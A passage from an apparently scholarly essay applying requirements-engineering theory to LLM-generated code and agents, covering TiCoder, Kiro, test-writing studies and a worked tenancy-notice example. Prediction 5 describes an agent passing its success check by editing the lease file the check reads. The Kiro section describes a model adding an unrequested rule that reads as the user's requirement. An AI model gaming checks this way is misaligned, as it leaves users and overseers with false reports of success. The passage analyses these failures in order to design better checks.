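Lahiri proposes two measures that would expose such a gap before anyone writes the program. A specification is sound if it accepts correct outputs and complete if it rejects incorrect ones. To estimate completeness, a tool takes a test with a correct output, changes the output in several ways, and counts how many of the changed outputs the specification rejects. For the contract above:

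| Changed output | Does the contract reject it? |
|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3, 4] | Yes, because 2 occurs twice in the input |
| [1, 3] | Yes, because 4 is missing |
| [1, 1, 3, 4] | No |
| [4, 3, 1] | No |

The contract rejects two of the four. The third row shows a mistake in the contract, but the last row is a mistake only if the user cares about order. No tool can settle that, because the request doesn't mention order.

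Expert reviewers also missed such a gap when they rated as "strong" a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and forbade repeats, so a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it, much as setting every variable to 0 or 1 satisfied Hoare's condition for division. Automated completeness checks found the gap.

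### Tests and postconditions, 2022 to 2024

TiCoder, which *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced, is an early system that asks users to approve tests. It works as follows:

1. The user describes a function in a sentence or two.
2. A language model writes several versions of the function and several tests.
3. TiCoder runs every test on every version.
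4. It shows the user the test that divides the versions most evenly and asks whether the test is right.
5. It discards the versions that conflict with the answer, and may then ask about another test.

TiCoder scores a test by counting the versions that pass and the versions that fail, then dividing the smaller count by the larger. If two versions pass and one fails, the score is 1/2. If all the versions pass, the score is 0, so TiCoder puts that test last. But the user most needs to be asked about such a test when they would call it wrong, because then every version is wrong.

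Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried the method on 15 programmers. Lahiri describes them as professional developers, but the list of participants puts nine of them in academia. Each person worked on three tasks. For each task they had to find the one correct program among five, the other four being faulty programs that GPT-3.5 had written. The researchers varied the help that people received:

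| Help from the assistant | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| None; all five programs appear at once | 40% |
| The user first judges two tests as right or wrong | 84% |
| The user first fills in the expected output of two tests | 64% |

Only the difference between 40 and 84 per cent was statistically significant. Participants also reported a lower mental workload with either kind of test.

One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with that answer accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues concede that people might not have caught a generated test that expected 3. Users' approval is therefore weaker evidence of intent than it appears, because the test they are shown influences their answer. Participants also judged programs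 against a description someone else had written, rather than their own intent.

In a larger trial without people, a reference solution answered TiCoder's questions. Averaged over four models and two sets of short Python tasks, the share of tasks on which the system's top suggestion was correct rose by about 46 percentage points within five questions. This is an upper limit on what real users could achieve, because they may be unsure which output they want, while a reference solution always gives a definite answer.

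Generated postconditions cover all inputs instead of one. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023) had models write them from the informal descriptions that accompany code. With ten attempts per function, the best results agreed with the function's tests in up to 75 per cent of cases. The postconditions also caught 64 bugs, one in eight by Lahiri's account, in Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from large Java projects. In one case, a geometry library's method for reversing a line lost numerical precision, and GPT-4 wrote postconditions that detected the loss.

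These figures are historical, since the models behind them are now several generations old. They also come from functions that only transform data. A reversed line in a geometry library exists only inside the program, so there is little need for K when the postcondition is correct.

### Specifications that replace or constrain the code

Lahiri illustrates the use of a domain-specific language with 3DGen, which translates the prose documents that define internet protocols into 3D, a language for data formats. A compiler then generates a parser, the part of a program that reads incoming messages, and a proof that the parser follows the 3D description. 3DGen has produced parsers for 20 standard formats. The language model writes the complete specification S, and nobody has to check the code separately. The requirement that two computers can communicate still depends on the domain assumption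 that the other computer's software, which someone else wrote, follows the same document.

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes Astrogator, a system that checks generated programs in Ansible, a language for setting up remote computers. The user confirms that a readable formal query expresses the request, and Astrogator tries to prove that the program satisfies the query. On 21 tasks, it verified correct code in 83 per cent of cases and identified incorrect code in 92 per cent.

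Astrogator also defines intent as the set of programs that the user would accept. Nobody can test directly whether a program is in this set, since only the user knows what they want, and the user may not know the programming language. Councilman and colleagues expect more programs to satisfy the query than the user would accept, because people leave things out. For example, a request to create a file may not mention who should own it.

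This definition includes facts about the world without listing them. On Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, a program must install the Python package numpy as python3-numpy, while on Red Hat's version several names work. Some generated programs used a name that was wrong for Debian. Such a program would be in the user's set if all the computers ran Red Hat but not if some ran Debian, even though the user wants the same thing in both cases. Jackson and Zave's account keeps the user's wish in R and the fact about package names in K, so changing the operating system changes K.

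### How Kiro looks for faults in requirements

Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon, turns a user's request into requirements, then a design, a list of tasks and finally code. Its developers call this spec-driven development, because the agent that writes the code works from those documents. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* describes an optional three-stage step that examines the requirements before the design begins.

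In the first stage, called refinement, a language model rewrites vague requirements as testable ones. One example is a website where landlords can delete a property. The original list requires the system to "remove the Property record" and, two lines later, to keep the record for audits. The model replaces both requirements with a rule that hides the record from users but keeps it available to administrators. It then works backwards from a successful deletion to identify what could prevent it, a method similar to obstacle analysis. This adds three rules, including one that rejects the deletion if the property has active leases.

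The user never mentioned leases. The rule makes sense for a landlord who clicks on the wrong building, but it blocks one who has sold a building with tenants in it. Anyone who reads the refined list will probably assume the landlord asked for the rule. This is how design decisions come to be called requirements, as Ralph complained.

The second stage translates each rule into logic. The formal model has three parts:

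- a schema, which declares the events, states, inputs and outputs that the rules mention;
- assertions, which express each rule in the form "if this condition holds, the system does that";
- background assertions, which record facts that the rules take for granted, for example that durations are never negative.

Kiro uses a language model to translate each rule, and because the model may give different answers each time, Kiro takes several translations. A solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can all be true together, groups the translations that have the same meaning. If nearly all of them mean the same thing, Kiro adopts that meaning. If their meanings differ widely, Kiro discards them, and someone has to reword the rule. If a few meanings account for most of the translations, Kiro finds a situation in which the two most common meanings give different results and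 asks the user about it. For "remove the record", it asks whether the record should be deleted entirely or hidden and kept for audits.

In the last stage, the solver looks for faults in the whole set of rules. Kiro's developers illustrate this with a shop:

1. When a customer submits an order and the goods are in stock, fulfil it.
2. When a customer submits an order and the goods are not in stock, place it on backorder.
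3. Never place an order on backorder.
4. When an order is cancelled, refund all its payments.
5. While an order is cancelled and refunded, do not fulfil it.

Rules 2 and 3 contradict each other whenever the goods are out of stock, which a careful reader would notice. The conflict between rules 1 and 5 is harder to spot, because it arises only if a customer resubmits an order that the shop has already cancelled and refunded. The solver also finds that no rule determines what the system should do with an order if nobody is submitting or cancelling it and it has not already been cancelled and refunded.

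A solver can find conflicts between requirements that a language model alone misses. *Working Document* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025), a survey of 94 papers on formalising requirements, reports that SAT-LLM, a similar combination of solver and language model, found 80 per cent of the conflicts in a set of requirements, while ChatGPT found 33 per cent. Kiro's developers publish no such figures.

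For each finding, the user is asked whether to keep the requirement or change it in a specified way. Users have to decide which reading they meant, which of two conflicting rules takes priority, and whether a gap is intentional. They can also let a language model answer for them, which saves time but loses their own answers, the only source of information about what they want.

### The background assertions

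The shop's rules are specifications, although Kiro calls them requirements. They connect inputs and outputs, and "in stock" is a variable in the shop's records. If a thief has emptied the shelf, as in Jackson's warehouse, a machine that follows rule 1 will promise goods that the shop doesn't have.

Kiro's background assertions, however, belong to K. Without them, the solver reports problems that could never occur. If the shop gives every submission a new order number, nobody can resubmit a cancelled order, and the conflict between rules 1 and 5 disappears. Kiro's developers call such knowledge the "dark matter" of requirements, because people in a field share it but rarely write it down. They think better models of the domain are the largest opportunity for improvement.

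Kiro currently asks the language model for background assertions several times and keeps those that recur often enough. This measures how consistently the model makes a claim, not whether the claim is true of this shop. A false assertion is more dangerous than a missing one. If the model wrongly asserts that a cancelled order never comes back, the solver will not report the conflict between rules 1 and 5, and the shop will discover it when a customer resubmits an order.

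Agreement between samples is limited evidence of correctness, even for a model's own code. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) compared programs that a model had written for the same task, using 16 models and two sets of short programming tasks. Disagreement between the programs revealed about two-thirds of the errors; in the rest, the programs agreed but were wrong. TiCoder and Kiro both use disagreement to decide what to ask, so a misreading that the model makes every time will probably never lead to a question.

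### When one model writes the code and the check

*Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, reports on a September 2025 seminar on specifications and AI at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. One working group was concerned that using the same model to generate both the code and its specification could introduce bias, and recommended using several models so that engineers could compare their output. The group also strongly rejected using language models for verification itself.

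Suppose a user wants [1, 3, 4] from the list with duplicates, but the model writes code that returns [1, 2, 3, 4]. If the user then asks for tests, the model may write one that expects [1, 2, 3, 4]. The code passes, though both the code and the test follow the wrong reading of the request. In Jackson and Zave's terms, a test copied from the program is an indicative statement about the machine, presented as a statement of what the user wants.

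In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how often this happens. They had five models write ten solutions to each task in three sets of Python problems. From the faulty solutions, they discarded those that failed more than half of the reference tests, then chose the hardest fault to detect for each task. Each model then wrote tests under various conditions. A test counted as detecting the fault if the faulty program failed it and a correct program passed.

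Tests that the models wrote from the task description alone, in a fresh session, detected about 25 per cent of the faults. Every other method did worse:

| What the model worked from | Faults detected, compared with the description alone |
|---|---|
| Description and faulty code | 13.2 points fewer |
| Faulty code only | 15.1 points fewer |
| A summary of the code, written first | 15.5 points fewer |
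| Step-by-step reasoning before writing tests | 13.4 points fewer |
| Questions to itself about its tests afterwards | 13.4 points fewer |
| The same conversation in which it wrote the code | 11.7 points fewer |

When a model could see the code, the description made almost no difference. Deliberately vague descriptions alone gave better results than a full description with the code. The number of tests and the share of the code they ran did not explain the gap. Tests written with the code in view often used inputs on which the program went wrong, so their expected outputs were probably wrong too, although Konstantinou and colleagues did not check this directly.

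The percentages are low partly because the faults were selected to be difficult, and the models were small or inexpensive ones such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The comparison between methods is more informative than the percentages, and it came out the same way for all five models. It also supports the simple precaution of writing tests before the code or in a session that never sees it. This removes the influence of the code, but the model may still misread the description in the same way twice. The study doesn't show how many of the missed faults came from such repeated misreadings.

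### A drone design and the case for domain experts

Mauricio Castillo-Effen of the aerospace company Lockheed told the seminar that researchers wrongly treat writing a specification as translation, which assumes that the requirements already contain everything the specification needs. He gave people and several AI agent systems the same task, designing adaptable drones for search and rescue, and compared how they got from informal aims to formal documents.

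The agents' documents were correct in form, but Castillo-Effen found that the agents had trouble keeping track of context and handling uncertainty. They settled details too early, carried mistakes from one document into the next, and let the meaning of terms drift. He called the results "specifictions". The human designers relied on background knowledge and restated the problem repeatedly before formalising anything. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) describes the same early commitment in language models that write systems-engineering documents. When asked to set the bounds of a problem, the models often went straight to detailed requirements.

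The seminar report gives no counts for the drone study and calls its results preliminary, and newer agents may keep track of context better. But the objection that the information isn't in the text applies to any model, however capable. A request for a rescue drone doesn't include the wind speeds in the valley where it will fly, so an agent has to find them out or make them up.

Zave discussed this problem at the seminar with Alcino Cunha and Eunsuk Kang. They thought a language model could help experts model a domain, by getting them started and pointing out failures they had overlooked, but that it was a bad idea to encourage non-experts to use one this way because they cannot properly evaluate its output. Finding overlooked failures could help with obstacle analysis, which is limited by what its participants know.

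Their view conflicts with a principle that Lahiri and Kiro's developers share, that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct. The principle is right for R, but a user's approval doesn't make a statement in K true. Sometimes, though, the user is the domain expert. A landlord probably knows more about leases than any programmer, and if the tool asked about a model's assumptions in plain questions like Kiro's, he could correct them without reading logic.

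Checking a model of the world also takes more work than these tools allow for. Zave reported that 62 per cent of the code in her formal model of computer networks exists only to validate it. Another group at the seminar, with Zave as a member, named the turnstile as an example of validation done well, but concluded that such examples had not made engineers aware enough of the importance of validation.

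### Which methods state their assumptions

Most methods for programmers formalise what the program does and leave assumptions about the world unstated. Lahiri defines specifications as descriptions of program behaviour, and none of his seven open problems concerns facts about the environment. TiCoder comes closest, because users can answer "undefined" when a test uses an input on which the function need not work, such as −4 for a square root function, and this answer records an assumption about what callers will supply.

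The claim does not hold for researchers who work on control systems. Their notations often have a place for K:

- *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) translated 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which cleans the blood of patients with kidney failure, into logic. All of them share one explicit set of domain constraints.
- *Natural Synthesis* (2026) had models translate plain descriptions into a format called TLSF and generate circuits from the result. As a prompt in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (2026) shows, TLSF lists assumptions separately from guarantees.
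- *INPROVF* (2025) starts from robot controllers with explicit assumptions about their surroundings, and uses a language model to repair a controller when an assumption fails.
- *An Evaluation of Requirements Modeling for Cyber-Physical Systems via LLMs* (2024), an older study, tested whether models could extract Jackson's problem diagrams, including the parts of the environment, from requirements documents.

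Park, who writes about agents that act outside a code base, goes further and lets K grow while the agent works.

Even when a specification has a place for assumptions, they may not match the world. The 85 variables in the hemodialysis study cover the machine's states and device parameters, so a constraint can relate one reading to another but apparently cannot mention the patient's condition. The guarantee for a robot controller holds only if its simplified model of the surroundings matches the physical world. A program generated from TLSF could also satisfy its formula by making an assumption false, as the robot did by parking in the corner of the maze.

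*Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that takes descriptions of people working with robots, such as a robot that delivers coffee. A language model extracts requirements, a second step removes those that a formal model cannot express, and a third step translates the rest into queries for a verification tool. The translations had the right meaning in 77.8 per cent of cases. The instructions for the filtering step explicitly assume that stationary machines have infinite resources and work without delay. No real coffee machine meets these assumptions, but they describe the formal model and so help determine which requirements it can represent.

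Of the 71 requirements the researchers identified by hand in three scenarios, 19 were not verifiable. Some refer to things that are unobservable in the model or missing from it. In their zoo example, Jackson and Zave kept such a requirement and used a domain assumption to connect it to events the machine could observe. Tagliaferro and colleagues' system discards such requirements and verifies the others.

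## 2026: a user's instruction treated as a requirement

Most tools that turn plain requests into specifications handle requests about programs. People also ask agents to change things outside the computer, where the argument from K and S to R has to cover more. Suppose a tenant tells an agent, "Give my landlord notice so that the lease ends on 31 March." The agent can read the tenant's files and use the tenant's email account. The tenant and the agent are invented, but the tenancy rules below are real.

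### The argument written out

The statements here stay in plain English, which postpones translating them into a formal language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, calls that translation the bottleneck in checking agents' plans.

The requirement R is that the lease ends on 31 March. The instruction also names a means, giving notice, although a landlord and a tenant can end a lease by agreement too. Six events matter:

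| Event | Shared with the agent? | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the lease | Yes | Machine |
| The text of the lease comes back | Yes | Environment |
| The agent sends an email | Yes | Machine |
| A reply arrives, or a bounce (an automatic message that delivery failed) | Yes | Environment |
| The landlord reads the email | No | Environment |
| The lease ends | No | Environment |

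A tool call and its result are separate events, because the machine starts one and the environment starts the other. Jackson and Zave count every event in the environment that the machine does not share as environment-controlled, which by definition includes the end of the lease.

A program that decides whether the agent has finished can use only the shared events. A plausible success condition is that the account contains a sent message that gives notice for 31 March, is dated 31 January or earlier, went to the email address on the lease, and did not bounce within a day. Getting from there to R takes at least three domain assumptions:

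- K₁: notice by email is valid.
- K₂: the address on the lease is one the landlord still uses.
- K₃: the notice period, taken to be two months, runs from the day of sending.

The message reaches the landlord (K₂) and counts as notice (K₁), and the two months are over by 31 March (K₃), so the lease ends.

Whether these assumptions are true depends on where the flat is. For most private tenants in England, the notice period has been two months since 1 May 2026, and notice can be given by letter, email or text, according to the UK government's *Renters' Rights Act overview for tenants*. *Giving Notice*, from the student housing charity Unipol, adds that an email or text counts if that is a normal method of communication.

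In Germany the same email would not be valid notice. *Basics of German Residential Tenancy Law* explains that section 568 of the German Civil Code requires notice in written form, which excludes email. *Ordinary Termination*, a page on the German flat-hunting site WG-Gesucht, says that the tenant must sign the notice, and that it must reach the landlord by the third working day of a month for that month to count towards the three-month notice period required by law. A tenant in Leipzig who wants to leave on 31 March therefore needs to get a signed letter to the landlord by the third working day of January. K₁ and K₃ are both false in Germany, but an email sent on 31 January still meets the success condition.

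The minimum notice also depends on the date. The English housing charity Shelter's *Tenant ends an assured or assured shorthold tenancy* gives the minimum before May 2026 as four weeks, or the length of the tenancy period if that was longer. A language model that learned tenancy law from older text could reasonably wait until late February.

Shelter's page also shows that the list is missing an assumption. Unless the landlord and tenant have agreed a notice period in writing, the two months' notice must end on the first or last day of a tenancy period. The tenant can meet this rule with 31 March if each period starts on the 1st. If each period starts on the 15th, the tenant can't end the lease on 31 March by giving notice earlier, and needs the landlord's agreement or a different date.

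### How much a passed check is worth

Suppose K₁ is true with probability 0.90, K₂ with 0.95 and K₃ with 0.97. These numbers are invented. Suppose also that the three are independent, that the lease ends on 31 March exactly when all of them are true, and that the agent always sends the message correctly. The check then passes every time, and the probability that the lease ends on the right day is

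0.90 × 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 0.83

Of 100 tenants whose check passed, about 17 still have a lease in April. Running the task again would not help any of them, because the second email would go to the same address under the same law.

Whether the assumptions are independent makes little difference here. The chance of failure is at most 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.03, so the requirement holds at least 82 per cent of the time however they are related. It holds at most 90 per cent of the time, because K₁ fails the other 10 per cent of the time. The other simplifications matter more. A landlord who is glad to have the flat back may accept an invalid notice, which would raise the figure, and the rule about the first or last day of a period would lower it.

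A natural improvement is to have the agent ask for a reply and count the task as done only when one arrives. Suppose 80 per cent of landlords who get the message reply with something like "Thanks, got it", and nobody replies from an out-of-date address.

| | Share of cases | Lease ends on 31 March |
|---|---|---|
| Reply arrives, check passes | 76% | 87% |
| No reply, check fails | 24% | 69% |
| All cases | 100% | 83% |

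The reply lets the agent observe K₂ instead of assuming it, so a pass is now stronger evidence that the requirement has been met. The total is still 83 per cent, because asking for an answer does not by itself end any more leases. More leases would end if the agent responded to silence by finding another address or telling the tenant to post a letter, and if enough time remained, which it would not if the agent first wrote on 31 January.

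The new check is also stricter than the requirement. In more than two-thirds of the cases where the landlord does not reply, the lease ends anyway, because a valid notice does not need a reply. The landlord is a biddable domain, so the agent can ask for a reply but cannot force one.

"Thanks, got it" gives no evidence for K₁ or K₃. A landlord in Leipzig could send that reply and later point out, correctly, that the notice was void. A reply such as "Agreed, the tenancy ends on 31 March" is much more useful in England, because the two sides can agree to end a tenancy early there, and the lease may then end even if the notice was defective. This assumes that whoever wrote the reply is entitled to speak for the landlord. If the tenancy is joint, Shelter says that all the tenants must agree to the surrender.

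### Six predictions

The lease is one invented case, but the reasoning behind it leads to six predictions that researchers can test on real agents.

1. Agents will pass their checks while the request fails, because an assumption is false.

Logically, if K and S together imply R, and the machine has met S, then R can fail only because some statement in K is false. The prediction is that such failures are common in ordinary use, and that someone who looks at what happened can name the false statement. *ACCORD* (2026) describes a request to delete a payment card from several applications. The agent deletes it from one and assumes, without checking, that no other application stores a card. The researchers could see the mistake because the applications were simulated and open to inspection. The agent would have met a success condition that covered only the first application. The prediction would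 be wrong if most cases where an agent passes its tests but R fails came from careless tests of S, such as one that checks that an email was sent but not who it was sent to.

2. When a wish concerns something the agent cannot observe, a stricter condition or a proxy will take its place.

In the zoo turnstile example, Jackson and Zave had to replace a condition on entries with a stricter one on pushes, because the machine had no signal for entries. The landlord's written agreement is a similar replacement for the lease ending. A message in the sent folder is only a proxy, because it usually accompanies the end of the lease but doesn't guarantee it. An engineer who makes a requirement stricter has to show that the new condition implies the old one, and so has to state the assumptions, but an agent or a hurried user can skip this step.

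*Agentic AI for Remote Sensing* (2026) finds that agents are usually designed to rely on proxies. Designers assume that the environment gives enough feedback to show whether an action was correct, and they judge success by signals such as logical consistency, signs that the task is complete, or scores from a trained evaluator. According to the paper, this is often reasonable for code and websites but not for analyzing satellite data, where much of what matters is hidden and steps that appear correct can lead to a scientifically invalid result.

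3. Facts about the setting will help where rewording the goal does not.

If a request fails because K is false, stating R more clearly doesn't fix the cause. The tenant could write "Make absolutely sure that the lease really ends on 31 March", and the agent might check the date twice and send the same email. "My landlord changed letting agencies last summer" is about as long and gives the agent a reason to doubt the address. The prediction applies only when the agent has understood the request. If the agent thinks the tenant wants to renew the lease, rewording will help.

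An experiment would have to account for the agent's questions. An emphatic goal might lead the agent to ask the tenant whether the address is still right, and the improvement would then come from the tenant's answer. Researchers could forbid questions or count them separately.

4. More tools will narrow the gap between passing and succeeding without closing it.

A new tool can give an agent access to a fact that was hidden from it. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) tested agents on a request for help with captions during a lecture. A podcast was playing, and the user's device was connected to a television. One model, Gemini 3 Flash, first called a function that reports where playback is going, found that it was the television, and turned the captions on there. Such a tool helps only if the agent uses it, and the paper lists acting without checking such facts as a recurring cause of failure.

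Each tool also adds the assumption that its report matches the world. If the lease agent could send and track registered letters, it would no longer need the assumption about email, but it would have to assume that the courier doesn't mark a letter as delivered after leaving it with a neighbour. No tool can report in January how things will stand on 31 March. A check should be able to cover the whole requirement only when the task's result lies entirely inside the computer, as in sorting a file. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly finds exact checks strongest where the state is structured, as in database fields, test results and transaction receipts.

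5. An agent that can change what its check relies on will sometimes pass by making an assumption false.

The relative consistency condition is meant to exclude machines of this kind. Domain assumptions are supposed to hold whatever the machine does, but an agent with access to the tenant's files can edit the lease. Suppose the first email bounces. The agent finds another address in an old message, writes it into the lease as a correction, and sends the notice there. The check passes because the message went to the address on the lease without bouncing, even though that address may belong to someone else with the same surname. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because correcting a record is a normal thing to do.

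*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns that an agent can optimise a proxy, change the object that the check evaluates, or select evidence that makes a wrong action look successful. It recommends fixing the objective, the log of actions, the identity of the environment and the source of each measurement before the agent starts, wherever possible. For the lease, the check would use a copy of the file made before the agent had access. Passes of this kind should stop when the agent can no longer write to anything the check reads, which is easy to test.

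6. Checks written from the same instruction will share its omissions.

The tenant's sentence does not mention the rent day, the country or any flatmates. If a second agent writes the check from that sentence alone, it will probably also look for a dated message, an address and no bounce. Konstantinou and colleagues' results on program tests suggest that using a fresh session keeps the check from copying the first agent's mistakes, but it can't supply what the tenant left out. According to Unipol, notice has different effects under individual and joint agreements, and an agent has no reason to cover this in a check if nobody has mentioned a flatmate. A checker that reads the lease should do better than one that reads only the instruction.

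*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, reports a related problem with skills, which are packaged instructions for a type of task. An inspection of six skills showed that anyone writing even a first check has to turn to the helper code for details missing from the instructions. The lease agent has no helper code to consult, and the tenant may be the only other source of information about the flatmates or the new letting agency. The survey also describes an agent that asks users about the goals, functions, technologies and constraints of a system they want built. A question about flatmates would have to come under constraints, and the agent might not ask it.

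### A job description for agents

*Agentic Problem Frames*, a February 2026 preprint by Chanjin Park of Seoul National University, addresses several of these problems. Park compares an agent without a proper specification to a gifted recruit who starts work without guidance. The recruit may use systems that are off limits, guess at whatever the orders leave out, and assume that completing every step means the job is done. Park proposes specifying what surrounds the model and leaving the model's internals alone.

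Park argues that nobody can fix an agent's specification at design time, because a request like "Prepare for my business trip to Busan next week" is incomplete. The model should instead produce a dynamic specification just before it acts:

(Eₜ, Cₜ) → Sₜ

Here Eₜ is the triggering event, such as the request, and Cₜ is the context that the system adds. The context has three parts: documents such as the company's travel rules, a memory of earlier jobs that went well, and descriptions of the available tools. For the trip to Busan, the resulting specification might include the price limit for hotels, the traveller's favourite hotel and a booking through the railway's system. The agent then goes round what the preprint calls the act-verify-refine loop:

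1. Act. The model produces the specification and carries it out, which changes the world from Wₜ to Wₜ₊₁.
2. Verify. The system establishes what has changed. A callback checks a fact, for instance that an e-ticket has arrived by email. A confirmation checks that the result is what somebody wanted, usually by asking the user.
3. Refine. The system adds the confirmed facts to its knowledge Kₜ. The enlarged knowledge, Kₜ₊₁, becomes part of the context for the next round.

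Distinguishing callback from confirmation is useful because it separates questions about the world from questions about wishes. Park also bars whoever carries out the work from approving it.

The Agentic Job Description is the document that an organisation writes before it puts the agent to work. It has five parts, and the preprint matches each to a letter from the older theory. It fills in the form for the travel assistant and for an agent that supervises industrial machinery:

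| Part | Letter | Travel assistant | Equipment manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | R | A completed itinerary with little effort from the traveller | Safe equipment and few unplanned stoppages |
| Workplace | W | The traveller, company email and calendars, booking systems | Sensors and controls, the parts-ordering system, site managers |
| Scope | M | May make temporary bookings; must block breaches of travel policy | May stop a machine; may not restart one without approval |
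| Operational context | S | Meeting times, travel rules, past preferences, booking tools | Equipment manuals, safety rules, past failures |
| Evaluation method | K | An e-ticket arrives by email; the traveller approves | A sensor shows zero revolutions; a manager approves the report |

The form uses S and K differently from Jackson and Zave. Travel rules and equipment manuals describe the environment, so they belong in K, but the form puts them under S. Its K contains procedures for checking whether the job is done, which are much closer to a success condition. As a result, the form has no place for the assumptions that connect these procedures to the world, and someone could complete every row without stating them. For example, a reading of zero revolutions shows that a machine has stopped only if the sensor works, and a sensor with a cut cable may also report zero.

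The travel assistant's mission has a similar weakness. Its goal is a completed itinerary, but the traveller wants to be in Busan in time for the meetings. Park's own advice is to write missions as results, such as "Prevent accident" rather than "Stop equipment".

For the lease, the form would still be better than the bare instruction. Somebody would have to collect the tenancy rules and decide whether the agent may edit files, and the flatmates might come up when the tenant is asked to approve the notice.

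### Does the loop converge?

Park claims that the loop brings the system ever closer to satisfying the requirement, and writes this as

lim(t→T) {Sₜ, Kₜ₊₁} ⊢ R

where T is the time at which the task ends. According to the preprint, this formula proves that reliability comes from repeated verification even when the model is a black box, and an agent whose specification keeps up with verified knowledge "inevitably reaches the point of trust".

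The formula states this conclusion without deriving it. The meaning of the limit is also unclear, because a limit needs some measure of distance and Park does not define how far a set of statements is from implying R. Since a derivation either exists or does not, there is nothing for the system to approach gradually. A related formula, {Sₜ} A {Kₜ₊₁}, borrows the form of Hoare's claims about programs, with the agent's action A in place of the program. But Hoare supplied rules for proving such claims from the program's text, and the preprint gives no rules for proving them about an action that a language model chooses.

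A more charitable reading is that an agent which keeps verifying will eventually know enough. That could be true under some conditions: the requirement depends on a limited number of unknown facts, the agent looks for each of them, its checks give correct answers, and the facts don't change. Even then the agent ends up with knowledge, which is different from success. Suppose that the tenant in Leipzig gives the instruction in late December, and that nobody has supplied the agent with German tenancy law:

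| Date | What the agent does | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| 28 December | Emails the notice | The message did not bounce |
| 4 January | Asks for a reply | The landlord wants a signed letter |
| 5 January | Gets the tenant to sign and post a letter | The courier has collected it |
| 9 January | Checks the tracking page | The letter arrived today, too late for January to count |

The agent learns more in every round, and by the end it has strong evidence that the requirement cannot be met. An agent that looked up the law first would have mailed the letter in December, but the formula does not depend on the order of the actions.

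Errors in verification are another difficulty. If each round adds one fact to the store, and 3 per cent of such facts are false, the chance that the store contains at least one false fact after ten rounds is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 per cent. Later rounds treat that false fact as confirmed. The loop reduces uncertainty only if some step also removes mistakes, and Park describes no such step.

The evidence consists of two examples worked out on paper, the travel assistant and the equipment manager. Park calls them a conceptual proof and ends by asking for partners to test the approach in real organisations. The preprint reports no running system, no count of completed tasks and no comparison with an agent that lacks the loop, so it is best read as a proposal about what to write down. Its claim that reliability comes more from the structure around a model than from the model's own reasoning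 may be right, but these examples can't show it, because the scenarios specify in advance what the model does.

*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) proposes a simpler loop for programmers that avoids part of the problem. A person writes down what starts the loop, a goal (preferably one a program can verify), how the agent works, how to check the result, and a stopping rule. The stopping rule must lead to one of several named endings: success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled, or out of resources. The agent in Leipzig would stop as "blocked" and hand the matter back to the tenant, who could ring the landlord. The scheme does not guarantee convergence. It also has no place to list assumptions, so an agent that had written to an out-of-date address in England would still report success.

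### Where the account fits agents badly

Under the 1997 conditions, someone checks K before anyone builds the machine, but an agent often learns about the world while it works. For example, it might open a lease, discover that the rent is due on the 15th, and need a new plan. This is the strongest part of Park's case for a dynamic specification.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) studies this situation in small artificial worlds. In one, the agent sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps. The designers never tell the agent its goal. They include a world only if an agent that knows the rules can succeed and an agent that doesn't will fail on its first attempt, so that they can attribute a failure to not knowing K. The rules are also a finite list of facts that someone can check, which makes these worlds much tidier than a tenancy.

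K can shrink during a task as well as grow. In *NAQD Env* (2026), a set of simulated workflows, each action depends on premises that later events may withdraw. When a premise is withdrawn, so are its copies and any premises derived from it. If the landlord sends an amended lease, the agent should therefore drop the address it noted from the old one. Park's store of confirmed facts has no such rule.

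Engineers can apply K, S ⊢ R again at each step, using the current K and S. But the formula doesn't help an agent decide when to stop investigating and act, and investigating has downsides. For example, if the agent asks the landlord whether notice by email is acceptable, the landlord learns that the tenant is planning to leave.

S also fits poorly, because a machine either meets a specification or doesn't, while a language model may follow an instruction in most runs and ignore it in others. *4D-ARE* (2026) concludes that goal-based methods such as KAOS and i* belong to an earlier era. These methods assume consistent behavior from agents, treat obstacles as exceptions and produce specifications for code, whereas language-model agents need prompts and explicit lists of what they must not do.

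This is partly unfair, because the agents in KAOS include people, who are also inconsistent. The bound on the probability that R fails also already has a term for a machine that sometimes fails to meet S. If the lease agent writes the wrong date in 2 per cent of runs, the bound rises from 18 to 20 per cent.

The harder problem is that a prompt is not a specification in Jackson and Zave's sense. They required that a programmer be able to make the machine perform or withhold an action directly. A prompt is a request that the model usually follows, so the model resembles a biddable domain. One could therefore count the model as part of the environment and keep the word "machine" for the ordinary program that runs the tools. That program can guarantee that no email leaves before the tenant has approved it, and "the model writes a correct notice" becomes a domain assumption that holds with some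 probability. This division is tidier, but people would have to agree on the boundary before anything went wrong, for the same reason as with the cracked solder joints.

The account also requires the customer to agree to R in advance, but people who use agents often work out what they want as results come in. Someone who asks for a trip to Busan may have no opinion about morning trains until the agent proposes one, and approving it is then closer to forming a preference than to reporting one. Nuseibeh's Twin Peaks model allows for this over the months of a software project, but with an agent it can happen in minutes.

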